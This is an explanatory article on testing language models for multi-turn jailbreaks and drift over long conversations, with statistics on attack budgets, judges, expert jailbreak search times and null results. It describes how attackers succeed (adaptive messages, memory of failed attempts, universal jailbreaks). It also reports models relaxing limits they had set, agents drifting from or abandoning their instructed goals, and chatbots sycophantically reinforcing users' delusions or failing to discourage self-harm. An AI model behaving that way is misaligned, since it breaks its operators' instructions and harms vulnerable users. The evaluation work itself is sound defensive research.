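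Repeating a harmful request can succeed even without a conversation that gradually manipulates the model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, without any jailbreak. A judge model found no successes when Llama answered each request once, but it found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests when Llama answered each one 100 times with the wording unchanged.

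Some of those 25 may be the judge's mistakes, because extra replies also give a judge more chances to be wrong. A judge that wrongly counts one harmless reply in 100 as a success has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in a batch of 100 harmless replies. A cruder check that looked only for common refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, although some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated.

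Scoring rules can give long conversations a similar advantage. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored several attacks both by the final reply alone and by whether any of the first ten replies was harmful. One multi-turn attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 5.0% of the time under the first rule and 66.7% under the second. Counting every reply is reasonable for a safety test, since a harmful answer does damage even if the model refuses later. But it gives a ten-turn attack ten chances to succeed, compared with one for a single message.

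Comparing the lengths of successful and failed attacks doesn't help either, because attackers stop when they succeed. In the attacks that *PsychoPass* (2026) analyses, successful conversations lasted 3.3 turns on average, and every failed one ran to the eight-turn limit. A reader who took these numbers at face value would conclude that long conversations protect the model.

### Comparisons with single messages

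A better test is to give similar attackers either one turn or several. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small model to talk an AI agent into using its tools in ways it would normally refuse. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent actually carried out the forbidden action, which avoids relying on unreliable judges. On difficult tasks, the single-turn attacker reached a peak success rate of 73.1% during training, and an attacker with up to three turns reached 77.4%. Both ended up writing similarly short messages, even though the single-turn attacker had room for much longer ones.

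This is good evidence that conversation added little in that setting. It is weaker evidence about long conversations, because three turns is short and the target had a weakness that one well-chosen message could exploit. The single-turn attacker rarely succeeded against some other models, with a success rate of 0.3% on GPT-5 Nano. The experiment doesn't show whether a longer multi-turn attack would have done better against those models.

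A trained attacker also looks efficient in the test because it has already made many of its mistakes during training. On the tasks it could solve, the untrained attacker needed an average of 52.3 attempts for its first success, and the trained one needed 1.3. Feng and colleagues found a similar effect with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Attacks that needed no training succeeded on at most 6.3% of requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while the attacker they had trained against that model succeeded on 38.4%.

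How much conversation helps also depends on the target model. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares single-turn and multi-turn methods on HarmBench requests. Against Qwen2.5 7B, the best single-turn method succeeded 71% of the time, and two well-known multi-turn methods succeeded 64% and 35% of the time. Against gpt-oss-20b, no single-turn method exceeded 4%, while the same two multi-turn methods reached 11% and 41%. A tester who tried only single messages would have badly underestimated the risk in gpt-oss-20b. However, the methods differ in more than their number of turns, so conversation may not explain all of the difference in success rates.

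*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations of two to six turns exposed more failures than single messages with the same harmful aims. But a separate attack program wrote the single messages, so the difference may partly reflect how well each set was written.

An average can also obscure which kinds of attack benefit from multiple turns. *APort Vault* (2026) reports attempts to make an AI agent carry out payments it should not have authorised. At levels 2 to 4 of the test, attacks succeeded 10 times in 38,204 single-turn attempts and 130 times in 36,436 multi-turn ones, a rate about 14 times as high. Almost all the difference came from one category, where successes rose from one to 112. In the other six categories combined, they rose from nine to 18, about twice the rate. A tester who read only the overall figure might spend a lot of money on long conversations for kinds of attack where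 they barely help.

A third possibility is that how the attacker uses the turns matters more than how many there are. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared planned attacks with matched increases in the length of the history or the number of queries. They found evidence that success depended more on how the attacker organised the request across the conversation. On this view, neither padding a conversation with irrelevant text nor repeating a refused request is a good substitute for planning. Their experiments covered only attacks within a single conversation.

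### The effective horizon

Once an attack has succeeded, researchers can remove some of its turns and see whether it still works. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, send only the last few of the attacker's messages in a new conversation. The wording stays the same, but the model writes new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that brings the attack about as far as the whole sequence did:

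effective horizon = the smallest *k* for which *v*(last *k* messages) ≥ *v*(all messages) − *ε*

Here *v* is a judge's score for the progress of the attack, and *ε* is the largest drop in score that the researchers allow.

Suppose an attack uses five messages and ends with a score of 5 out of 5, and *ε* is zero. The fifth message scores 2 when sent alone, the fourth and fifth together score 3, and the last three score 5. The effective horizon is therefore three messages, or 0.6 of the original sequence.

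Across 111 successful five-turn attacks, this ratio averaged 0.51, so about two and a half of the five messages were enough. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only their final message. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because the new replies are partly random and a short sequence can succeed by luck.

He et al. instead removed one earlier exchange at a time, left the others in place and had the model write a new final reply. In successful attacks, the new reply was still harmful 52.9% of the time. The exchanges removed in the other 47.1% of cases appeared to be necessary, although some of those replies may have changed by chance, since a new reply can differ even when the history is unchanged.

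Both results show that successful attacks contain a lot of unnecessary history. But many attacks did need some of the earlier conversation, which is evidence against the idea that longer attacks succeed only because they allow more tries. If the earlier turns were just failed attempts, the last message alone would usually have been enough.

The removed turns may still have been necessary for finding the attack. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker may learn from the early replies what to ask later. A tester who can replay the last three messages on their own might never have thought of them without the first two. The effective horizon therefore measures how much history it takes to make the model fail, but gives little indication of how hard the failure was to find.

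### Equal budgets and equal judges

Multi-turn attacks are also hard to compare because their designers choose different budgets and judges. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five of them on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They ran each attack first with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions with the target, and then with a limit of ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no fresh starts. They also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if three judges all agreed.

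The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten interactions, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
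| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack looks more than three times as effective as Crescendo with the original settings, but Crescendo is more effective when both have the same budget and judges. Most of Foot-In-The-Door's apparent success came from a lenient judge, while ActorBreaker's depended more on its large budget. The three-judge rule may be too strict, since one mistaken judge can reject a real success, but it applies equally to all the attacks.

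The five-attack experiment shows that a high published success rate may come from a larger search or an easier test. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same problem when comparing two other methods. One led by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 after the researchers changed how many replies each method could use and how one method searched. The five-attack experiment can't show whether conversation beats a series of single messages, because all five attacks use several turns.

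Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks to see which ones mattered, and found that the way an attack wrote its messages made the most difference. The two strongest attacks wrote each message after reading the conversation so far, while the others planned their messages in advance. Repeated random runs of one general strategy eventually did about as well as a prepared list of different strategies. So extra tries help, but an attacker who responds to the model's replies makes better use of them.

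*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies what an attacker should remember. The attacking program keeps short notes on which attempts failed and why, while the target's history omits the failed exchanges. The researchers compared it with three earlier methods and limited every method to 20 queries per run, including retries.

Against GPT-4o, the program succeeded on 24.4% of HarmBench requests in a single run. The best earlier method succeeded on 15.6% in five runs, with up to 100 queries in all. The program had a similar advantage on two of the other five targets. Tests with some of its parts removed indicated that most of the gain came from its memory of failed attempts. All the targets date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

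This advantage came from making better use of past failures, without extra queries or a longer conversation history for the target. It also makes note-taking by human testers look more valuable. Thirty sessions by a tester who records why each approach failed differ from thirty sessions by people who never compare notes, even if the conversations are equally short.

### Multi-turn tests of Claude Fable 5.1

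Anthropic ran multi-turn tests of Claude Fable 5.1 alongside the single-turn tests described earlier. Its policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. A new set of tests on covert influence campaigns, for example, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which the user's deceptive purpose emerges gradually. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

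The table shows pass rates in two sensitive areas, with Anthropic's margins of error for the multi-turn tests. Each area has its own grading rules, so the rates aren't comparable between areas.

| Area and setting | Single request | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, no system prompt | 99.30% | 60% (± 14) |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 94% (± 7) |
| Child safety, no system prompt | 99.90% | 84% (± 6) |
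| Child safety, claude.ai | 99.98% | 100% |

Extra chances to fail probably don't explain the drop from 99.30% to 60%. If the model handled every reply as well as it handled single requests, it would get through ten replies without a fault 93% of the time, and through 40 about 75% of the time. The conversation history may cause the drop, but the simulated user may also ask harder questions than those in the single requests, and the graders may apply stricter rules to a whole conversation. Sending the same final messages with and without the earlier turns would help separate these causes.

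Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts. They found that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set and sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted. These patterns were not widespread, and the system prompt on claude.ai reduced them. The model also kept to some important limits. In one influence test, it helped with the legitimate messages of a social media campaign but refused to help disguise the accounts as independent voices.

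A single-turn test can't show a model relaxing a limit it set earlier, because the model has to refuse something first and then face another request. Graders also need to see the whole conversation, since a reply that looks acceptable on its own may contradict a refusal two turns earlier.

### What five turns miss, and what a fair comparison needs

A tester who stops every conversation after five turns will still catch many of the failures that automated attackers find. The attacker built by Feng and colleagues could use up to ten turns, but its successful attacks took a median of two. *PsychJail* (2026) reports a median of one turn, but its training rewarded early success. Neither attacker could continue to turn 50, so these results provide little evidence about failures that late in a conversation.

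Some attacks succeed just after the limit. Wei and colleagues continued conversations in which an attack had failed after five turns, allowing five more. Across six models, this raised the overall success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points for one attack method and 14.2 for another. With the first method, the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 13.8% to 22.0%. A tester who stopped each conversation at five turns would have missed these extra successes, though a second five-turn attempt might have found some of them.

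The same experiment suggests that extra history can also hinder the attacker. When the attacks continued from a shortened version of their best earlier point, the gains were 17.4 and 19.2 points. A tester may therefore learn more from starting over than from turn eleven of a conversation that has made no progress.

A five-turn limit matters more for other kinds of failure. It leaves little room for the model to set a boundary, return to ordinary work and later relax that boundary. Five turns are also too few to show drift, in which a model gradually departs from its instructions without any attacker, or to replace the many hours an expert needs to learn how a system behaves. Even a very long session would miss a harmful project that someone splits between separate sessions. Li and colleagues note that detecting this requires a view across those sessions, since each may look innocent alone.

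To find out whether the conversation itself matters, a tester could send 100 messages for each request in three ways.

| Setup | History the model sees | What the attacker learns from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions of one turn, with the same message each time | None | Nothing |
| 100 sessions of one turn, with a new message each time | None | All earlier replies |
| 20 sessions of five turns | Up to four earlier turns | All earlier replies |

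If new messages succeed more often than the repeated one, the attacker benefits from variety and from learning. If the five-turn sessions succeed more often than 100 separate new messages, the conversation itself helps beyond the benefit of extra tries. Comparing only the repeated message with the five-turn sessions would mix the two effects, as many published comparisons do.

The tester would need to use the same requests, model settings and judge in all three setups, and give every attacker the same training and preparation. The scoring must also match. If any harmful reply counts as a success in the five-turn sessions, then any harmful reply among the 100 single-turn sessions must count too. Retries and abandoned conversations should count toward the total of 100. If one setup stops at its first success, the others should too.

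Equal numbers of messages can still require different amounts of computing because, as in long audits, the model processes the earlier conversation again at every turn. If all turns are the same length, 20 sessions of five turns process three times as much text as 100 sessions of one turn. A tester could therefore send about 300 single messages with the computing used for those 20 conversations. The longer sessions would be worthwhile only if they found failures that 200 more single messages would not.

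## Drift in long conversations and long agent tasks

Even without an attacker, a model may drift away from its instructions or its initial behavior during a long conversation, though its weights stay the same.

Microsoft had this problem in February 2023, soon after it gave early users a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Some of them published long conversations in which the chatbot had turned hostile or declared its love. On 15 February, Microsoft wrote on its Bing blog that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that didn't fit its intended tone. Two days later it limited sessions to five turns, a limit it later raised in steps. The limit was crude, but it made short tests more adequate, because users limited to five turns can't reach a failure that starts at turn 15.

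### Three explanations

One explanation is that instructions have less influence as the history grows. To generate each token, a model spreads a fixed amount of attention over the preceding text. If the shop's instructions take up 500 tokens, they make up half of a 1,000-token history but only 1% of a 50,000-token one. Models don't spread attention evenly, so the instructions' influence may not shrink in the same proportion.

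*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises research on this idea, including a 2024 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested fading attention as a cause. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the experiment had LLaMA-2-70B, now a very old model, talk to itself.

Another explanation is imitation. Developers first train a model to continue text, so it tends to repeat patterns in the conversation, including those in its own replies. If the shop's assistant waives the rule on opened goods at turn 12, the history then contains an example that the model may follow in later turns.

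Small concessions may also accumulate. An assistant might give a customer one extra day to return a parcel, then a week, then a refund on goods that the policy excludes. It goes a little further each time because it compares each request with its last concession instead of with the policy. Imitation alone would lead it to repeat its first concession.

Researchers have tested fading attention and imitation directly, by changing the history and measuring what happens. The evidence on accumulating concessions is less direct.

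### A trading agent with two goals

The most detailed of these tests is a simulated trading task by Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*. An AI agent managed a fictional firm's investments, one quarter at a time. It saw growth forecasts for the available stocks, could look up each company's carbon emissions, and then bought or sold. The system prompt gave it a goal, such as minimising emissions. High-emission stocks grew much faster than the others, so the agent couldn't both minimise emissions and maximise profits.

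In some runs, the agent received messages over 30 quarters that argued for the other goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that green investments were costing retirees money. No message told the agent to change its goal.

Other runs began with a temporary goal. The system prompt told the agent to maximise profits until the firm's assets reached $5 billion, then sell its high-emission stocks and minimise emissions. The agent had to notice for itself when the firm reached the target. The researchers made this first phase last up to 64 quarters, then measured the agent's behaviour over the next ten.

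They scored drift by comparing each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no temporary goal:

drift through action = share invested in line with the goal in the baseline − the same share in the test

The drift score is the share of available money that the agent invests in suitable stocks in the baseline, minus that share in the test, with negative results counted as zero. If an agent invests 80% in the baseline and 60% in the test, its score is 0.2. When the agent had first been given a temporary goal, the researchers also measured drift through inaction, which is failing to sell the stocks bought for that goal. This score is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks, minus the same share in the baseline.

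| Model | Pressure only, with profit as the goal and a brief system prompt | After a temporary goal, with an emphatic system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | None through action in 240 runs, slight through inaction in the hardest cases |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Increased with the length of the first phase |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost none through action without pressure, but increasing through inaction |
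| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial after 16 quarters, even without pressure |

The emphatic prompt told the agent that it had only one goal and should completely ignore the other. This almost eliminated drift when pressure was the only difficulty, so some of the high scores in the middle column may reflect a vague instruction. The prompt didn't solve the problem when the agent had first pursued a temporary goal and then had to stop doing what it had done for many quarters.

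Claude 3.5 Sonnet held to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted after 16 quarters, or roughly 22,000 tokens if the quarters were equally long. A test of ten quarters would have ended before the agent was due to change goals.

### Testing the explanations

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift by replacing the first phase with a single message that repeated one token thousands of times. The instructions were just as far back, but the history contained no profit-seeking for the agent to copy. Drift fell substantially for every model, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell its old stocks. Distance alone explains little of the drift in this task. But a repeated token is probably easy to ignore, so meaningful text might still draw the model's attention away from the instructions.

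To test for imitation, the researchers replaced the agent's own messages and tool calls in the first phase with meaningless strings. An agent that copied this pattern would stop using its tools. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original task tended to be affected most. But most of these correlations could have been due to chance, and the researchers call the result only suggestive.

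They also swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history. Sonnet had never drifted through action after its own history, but it did after GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were also too small to rule out chance.

### Drift that one agent inherits from another

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. During 30 quarters of pressure, none of them drifted, apart from minor fluctuations, but GPT-4o mini still did.

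The researchers then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and let them manage the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly adopted the drift and increased it. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal.

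The task was even harder when GPT-4o mini's history included a temporary goal that lasted 32 quarters. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters. Most of the other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks, although the system prompt told them to use the whole budget.

This is better evidence for imitation than the meaningless strings were, because the models copied realistic behaviour. It matters in practice because a company may replace the model behind an agent halfway through a task. It also suggests a quick way to test for drift. But the history in each setting came from a single GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend on the details of that run.

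A model's past actions can also lead it to keep pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profits for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably switched.

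Asking an agent to state its goal is an easy check, but it has become less useful. In the 2025 experiment, models that drifted more were also more likely to state the wrong goal. The newer models could often state the right goal while failing to follow it, so testers have to look at what the agent does.

Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent was told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones but was under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models resisted the pressure, and most recovered well after a history in which the agent had drifted, so the trading results may not apply to other tasks. The score measures only obedience to the system prompt, and many people would prefer an agent that drifted here.

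### Running a business for longer

The trading task is short by the standards of current agents. Menon and colleagues cite a much longer test from 2025, *Vending-Bench*, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. The agents ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. The runs used more than 20 million tokens, about 200 times as many as the longest trading runs.

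Even capable models sometimes failed badly. They misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and rarely recovered afterward. Results varied widely between models. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these failures and when the context window filled, so the agents weren't simply running out of room for their instructions. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a better guide to how a long task can fail than to how often current agents fail.

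Some of these mistakes need time to develop. An agent can't forget an order until it has placed one and done other work while waiting for the delivery. A tester who stops watching once the agent places the order will see nothing wrong.

### Changes in character during ordinary work

Persona drift is a model's shift away from the helpful assistant character it was trained to have. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in 57 real coding-agent sessions of 28 to 2,484 user turns. They copied the history at several points and, continuing from each copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They compared each answer with one the model gave after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner.

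In tests with one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real history. Across all 57 sessions, the shift was present at the first of ten checkpoints and then shrank slightly. Some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of agent steps. The long session had about eight steps per user turn, so a ten-turn session can include tens of steps.

Slow accumulation doesn't easily explain this pattern, because histories from unrelated sessions had a similar effect. The shift seems to come from having any real work in the history. Summarising the history to save space didn't reliably remove the shift.

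The size of the effect is doubtful. The average shift was positive in some of the five judge models' scores and negative in others, although the scores agreed on which of the main models shifted more. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, the most of the newly tested models, and GPT-6 shifted by almost nothing. A coding agent that says it likes Python is also fairly harmless. The more practical problem was that some models added unwanted text when asked for a single command after a long session.

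The topic of a conversation can affect drift more than its length does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models and found a direction in their internal activity that tracks how closely a model keeps to its assistant character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to that character when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user was working through emotional problems or pressing the model about its own nature.

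Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message alone explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on this scale, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. This suggests that the models mostly responded to what the user had just written rather than drifting a little further each turn. A tester might therefore see much of the drift early by choosing the right topic. But users' messages also depend on the conversation so far, and few people open with what they would write at turn 15.

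### Changes in stated views

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions before and after a ten-round debate with another model. GPT-5's stated position shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. When the researchers gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a view, each model's choices shifted in about 40% of cases.

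A related experiment varied the number of rounds of one-sided persuasion from two to ten. Stated views changed early and then levelled off, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A short session might therefore detect the change in a model's stated views but miss much of the change in its behaviour.

Not every change is a failure, since a model that never responds to a good argument isn't much use in a debate. Some changes may be random. Reading had a smaller effect than debate. GPT-5's stated views shifted in 13.5% of cases after it read long political texts, and Grok 4's shifted in 27.2%.

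### Distress and delusions

Drift is most worrying when the user is vulnerable. In its August 2025 statement about long conversations, OpenAI gave the example of someone who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

OpenAI later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, the company announced that further updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. These figures must come from different tests, because a rate above 95% can't rise by half. The improvements are also hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% rise could mean going from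 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

*DelusionEval*, an independent study by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), measured the effect of length more directly. It used real transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave current models part of a transcript, usually up to 20 messages, and graded the next reply. They then added earlier messages from the same conversation. This is a good design because the user's latest message stays the same while the history gets longer.

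When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time with 350 extra messages of earlier conversation. A ten-turn extract would have revealed the problem but understated its rate by about a quarter. Only some conversations had 350 earlier messages, and those may also have been harder in other ways.

In tests of GPT-5.4, Moore and colleagues also separated the effect of the history's length from the effect of similar behaviour already in it. Each 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points, so imitation of earlier replies doesn't seem to explain the whole effect. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o, so the newer models were again continuing another model's history and might never have reached the same point themselves.

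Newer models did better in some ways but not others. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. However, Claude Opus 4.7 encouraged an emotional relationship with the user about twice as often as the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who gradually became psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat the messages as possible signs of illness.

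| First message at which the model recognised possible illness | Models |
|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5; GPT-5.1 Instant |
| 14 | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| 21 to 26 | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |

A test that stopped after ten messages would not have distinguished GPT-5.1 Thinking from the four models that never recognised the problem. Earlier recognition isn't always better. The early messages were fairly mild, and Sterna and colleagues consider Claude Haiku 4.5's response at message 3 premature. Recognition also didn't guarantee a good response. Neither GPT-5.1 model ever advised the user to take a break from the chatbot, while the three Claude 4.5 models did so on at least 23 of the 30 days. Each model had only one conversation, so some of the exact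 positions may be due to chance.

A short test can rank two models in the wrong order. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with simulated users who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. In ChatGPT itself, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end. A tester who stopped at turn 5 might have preferred GPT-4o. The study covered only 14 scenarios, and its two human graders agreed only moderately.

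### When the user drifts too

Long conversations also change the user, and small concessions by the model may add up through that change. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses the chats of 19 people who had severe delusional episodes, and finds that the user and the chatbot amplified each other's false beliefs over time.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a sycophantic chatbot could draw even a perfectly rational user into delusion. The chatbot can do this without stating anything false, by selecting only the true facts that support the user's suspicion.

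Suppose a chatbot user gives a conspiracy theory a 1% chance of being true. Each reply mentions a true fact that would be twice as likely if the theory were right, and the user takes these facts as a fair sample of the evidence. The odds double with each reply, rising from 1:99 to 1,024:99 after ten replies, a probability of about 91%. A judge who checked each reply for errors would find none, and the chatbot's behaviour would be the same at turn ten as at turn one. To notice the problem, a tester has to track the user's beliefs, or at least ask which facts the replies left out.

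### What a ten-turn session would have shown

The table counts a quarter in the trading task as one turn. Some of the answers are estimates because not all the studies measured when a failure first appeared.

| Study or product | When the behaviour appeared | Would ten turns have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chat, 2023 | In sessions of 15 or more questions | Mostly not |
| LLaMA-2-70B, 2024 | Within eight rounds | Yes |
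| Arike and colleagues, temporary goal | After 16 quarters for GPT-4o mini; almost never for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| Menon and colleagues | Not in 30 quarters of pressure for newer models, but within ten quarters of taking over a drifted history | Only with the drifted history |
| *Vending-Bench*, 2025 | During runs of over 20 million tokens | Very unlikely |
| Ding and colleagues | Almost immediately for some models, after tens of agent steps for others | Yes, for many models |
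| Lu and colleagues | Within 15 turns, on emotional or philosophical topics | Probably, on the right topic |
| Geng and colleagues | Early for stated views, increasingly up to round ten for behaviour | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "After many messages" | Unknown |
| Moore and colleagues | Within 20 messages, and more often with 350 added | Yes, but at too low a rate |
| Sterna and colleagues | Recognition came at messages 3 to 26, or never | Not enough to separate late recognition from none |
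| Kirgis and colleagues | GPT-4o suggested help less often after turn 4; GPT-5 did so most near turn 20 | Only in part |

Several of the "yes" answers depend on a good starting point. Moore and colleagues used extracts from the middle of long, troubled conversations, and a tester who opens a new chat would first have to write a convincing version of that history.

The table also doesn't show how long the shop's test sessions should be. To work that out, the shop would need to know the hazard at each turn, which means running many long conversations and recording the turn at which each one first goes wrong. If the hazard peaks at turn 8 and then falls, the shop would do better to spend its money on more sessions of about ten turns than on longer ones.

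## What expert campaigns find with more hours

A jailbreak may work on almost every try and need no long history, but the shop's tester, who has 90 minutes and has never attacked a model, probably won't find it. Professional attackers regularly find jailbreaks, and they often record how long the search took.

### Hours to the first success

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of tests on more than 30 leading AI systems. Experts at the institute, a government body, attack companies' safeguards so that the companies can fix the weaknesses. The experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, and had found one in every system they attacked.

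Two of those systems came out six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the first and more than seven hours on the second. The first search was quick because a suitable attack was already public, while the second required a new one. A tester limited to 90 minutes would have broken the first system and reported no universal jailbreak for the second.

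The head of the institute's red team, Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, gave similar comparisons between topics and between companies.

| Comparison | Shorter search | Longer search |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems that came out six months apart | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful topics and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from two companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

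Results differ by topic because companies build their strongest protections, such as separate models that monitor the conversation, around a few dangerous subjects. Seven hours of resistance on biology is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will keep to the shop's refund policy, which probably has no such protection.

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric". One reason it is rough is luck, since each figure appears to come from a single search. If two systems were equally hard to break and each search had a constant chance of success per hour, one search would still take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation here because a new attack was needed. But even if the second system was harder, one success after seven hours is consistent with an average search time from about two to about 275 hours.

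The recorded hours also leave out preparation. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, and Davies says that his team's methods have improved along with companies' defences. Search times could therefore stay steady even as both sides improve. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also gives about six hours, apparently for the same test. This is close to the earlier seven hours, but the topic, the company's defences and the attackers' experience may all have differed. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

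Companies also report how often a model refuses a set of known attacks. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a real improvement, but we can't use it to estimate how many hours an expert would need to break the model, because an expert would drop the attacks that fail and work on new ones.

### How to read a search that found nothing

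Suppose that testers have a constant chance *λ* of finding a jailbreak in each hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is

e^(−*λT*)

The probability of no success in *T* hours falls to 5% when the hourly success rate *λ* is about 3/*T*, which is the rule of three with hours in place of tries. A campaign of 74 hours without a success therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 3/74, or about 4% per hour. At that confidence level, it can't rule out that such testers would succeed after about 25 hours on average.

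| Hours without a success | Shortest average search time that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 minutes |
| 20 | 6.7 hours |
| 74 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 334 hours |

The 25 hours is a limit, not an estimate. A tester who knows nothing else about the system should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 74 hours, by the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for aircraft software.

The chance of success per hour is probably not constant, because testers learn. Suppose the first 74 hours had a 20% chance of success. If the chance per hour stays constant, the next 74 hours also have a 20% chance. If it rises steadily from zero as the testers learn, the next 74 hours have a 49% chance, and a company that stops after the first 74 stops just as its testers are becoming useful. The chance per hour can also fall when testers run out of ideas, and then it would be better to bring in new people.

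Learning also matters when many people share the hours. If a jailbreak takes at least 15 hours of study to find, a thousand people working for one hour each won't find it, though ten people working for 100 hours each might. Both campaigns total 1,000 hours, so they would look equal in the table.

### The external tests of Claude Fable 5.1

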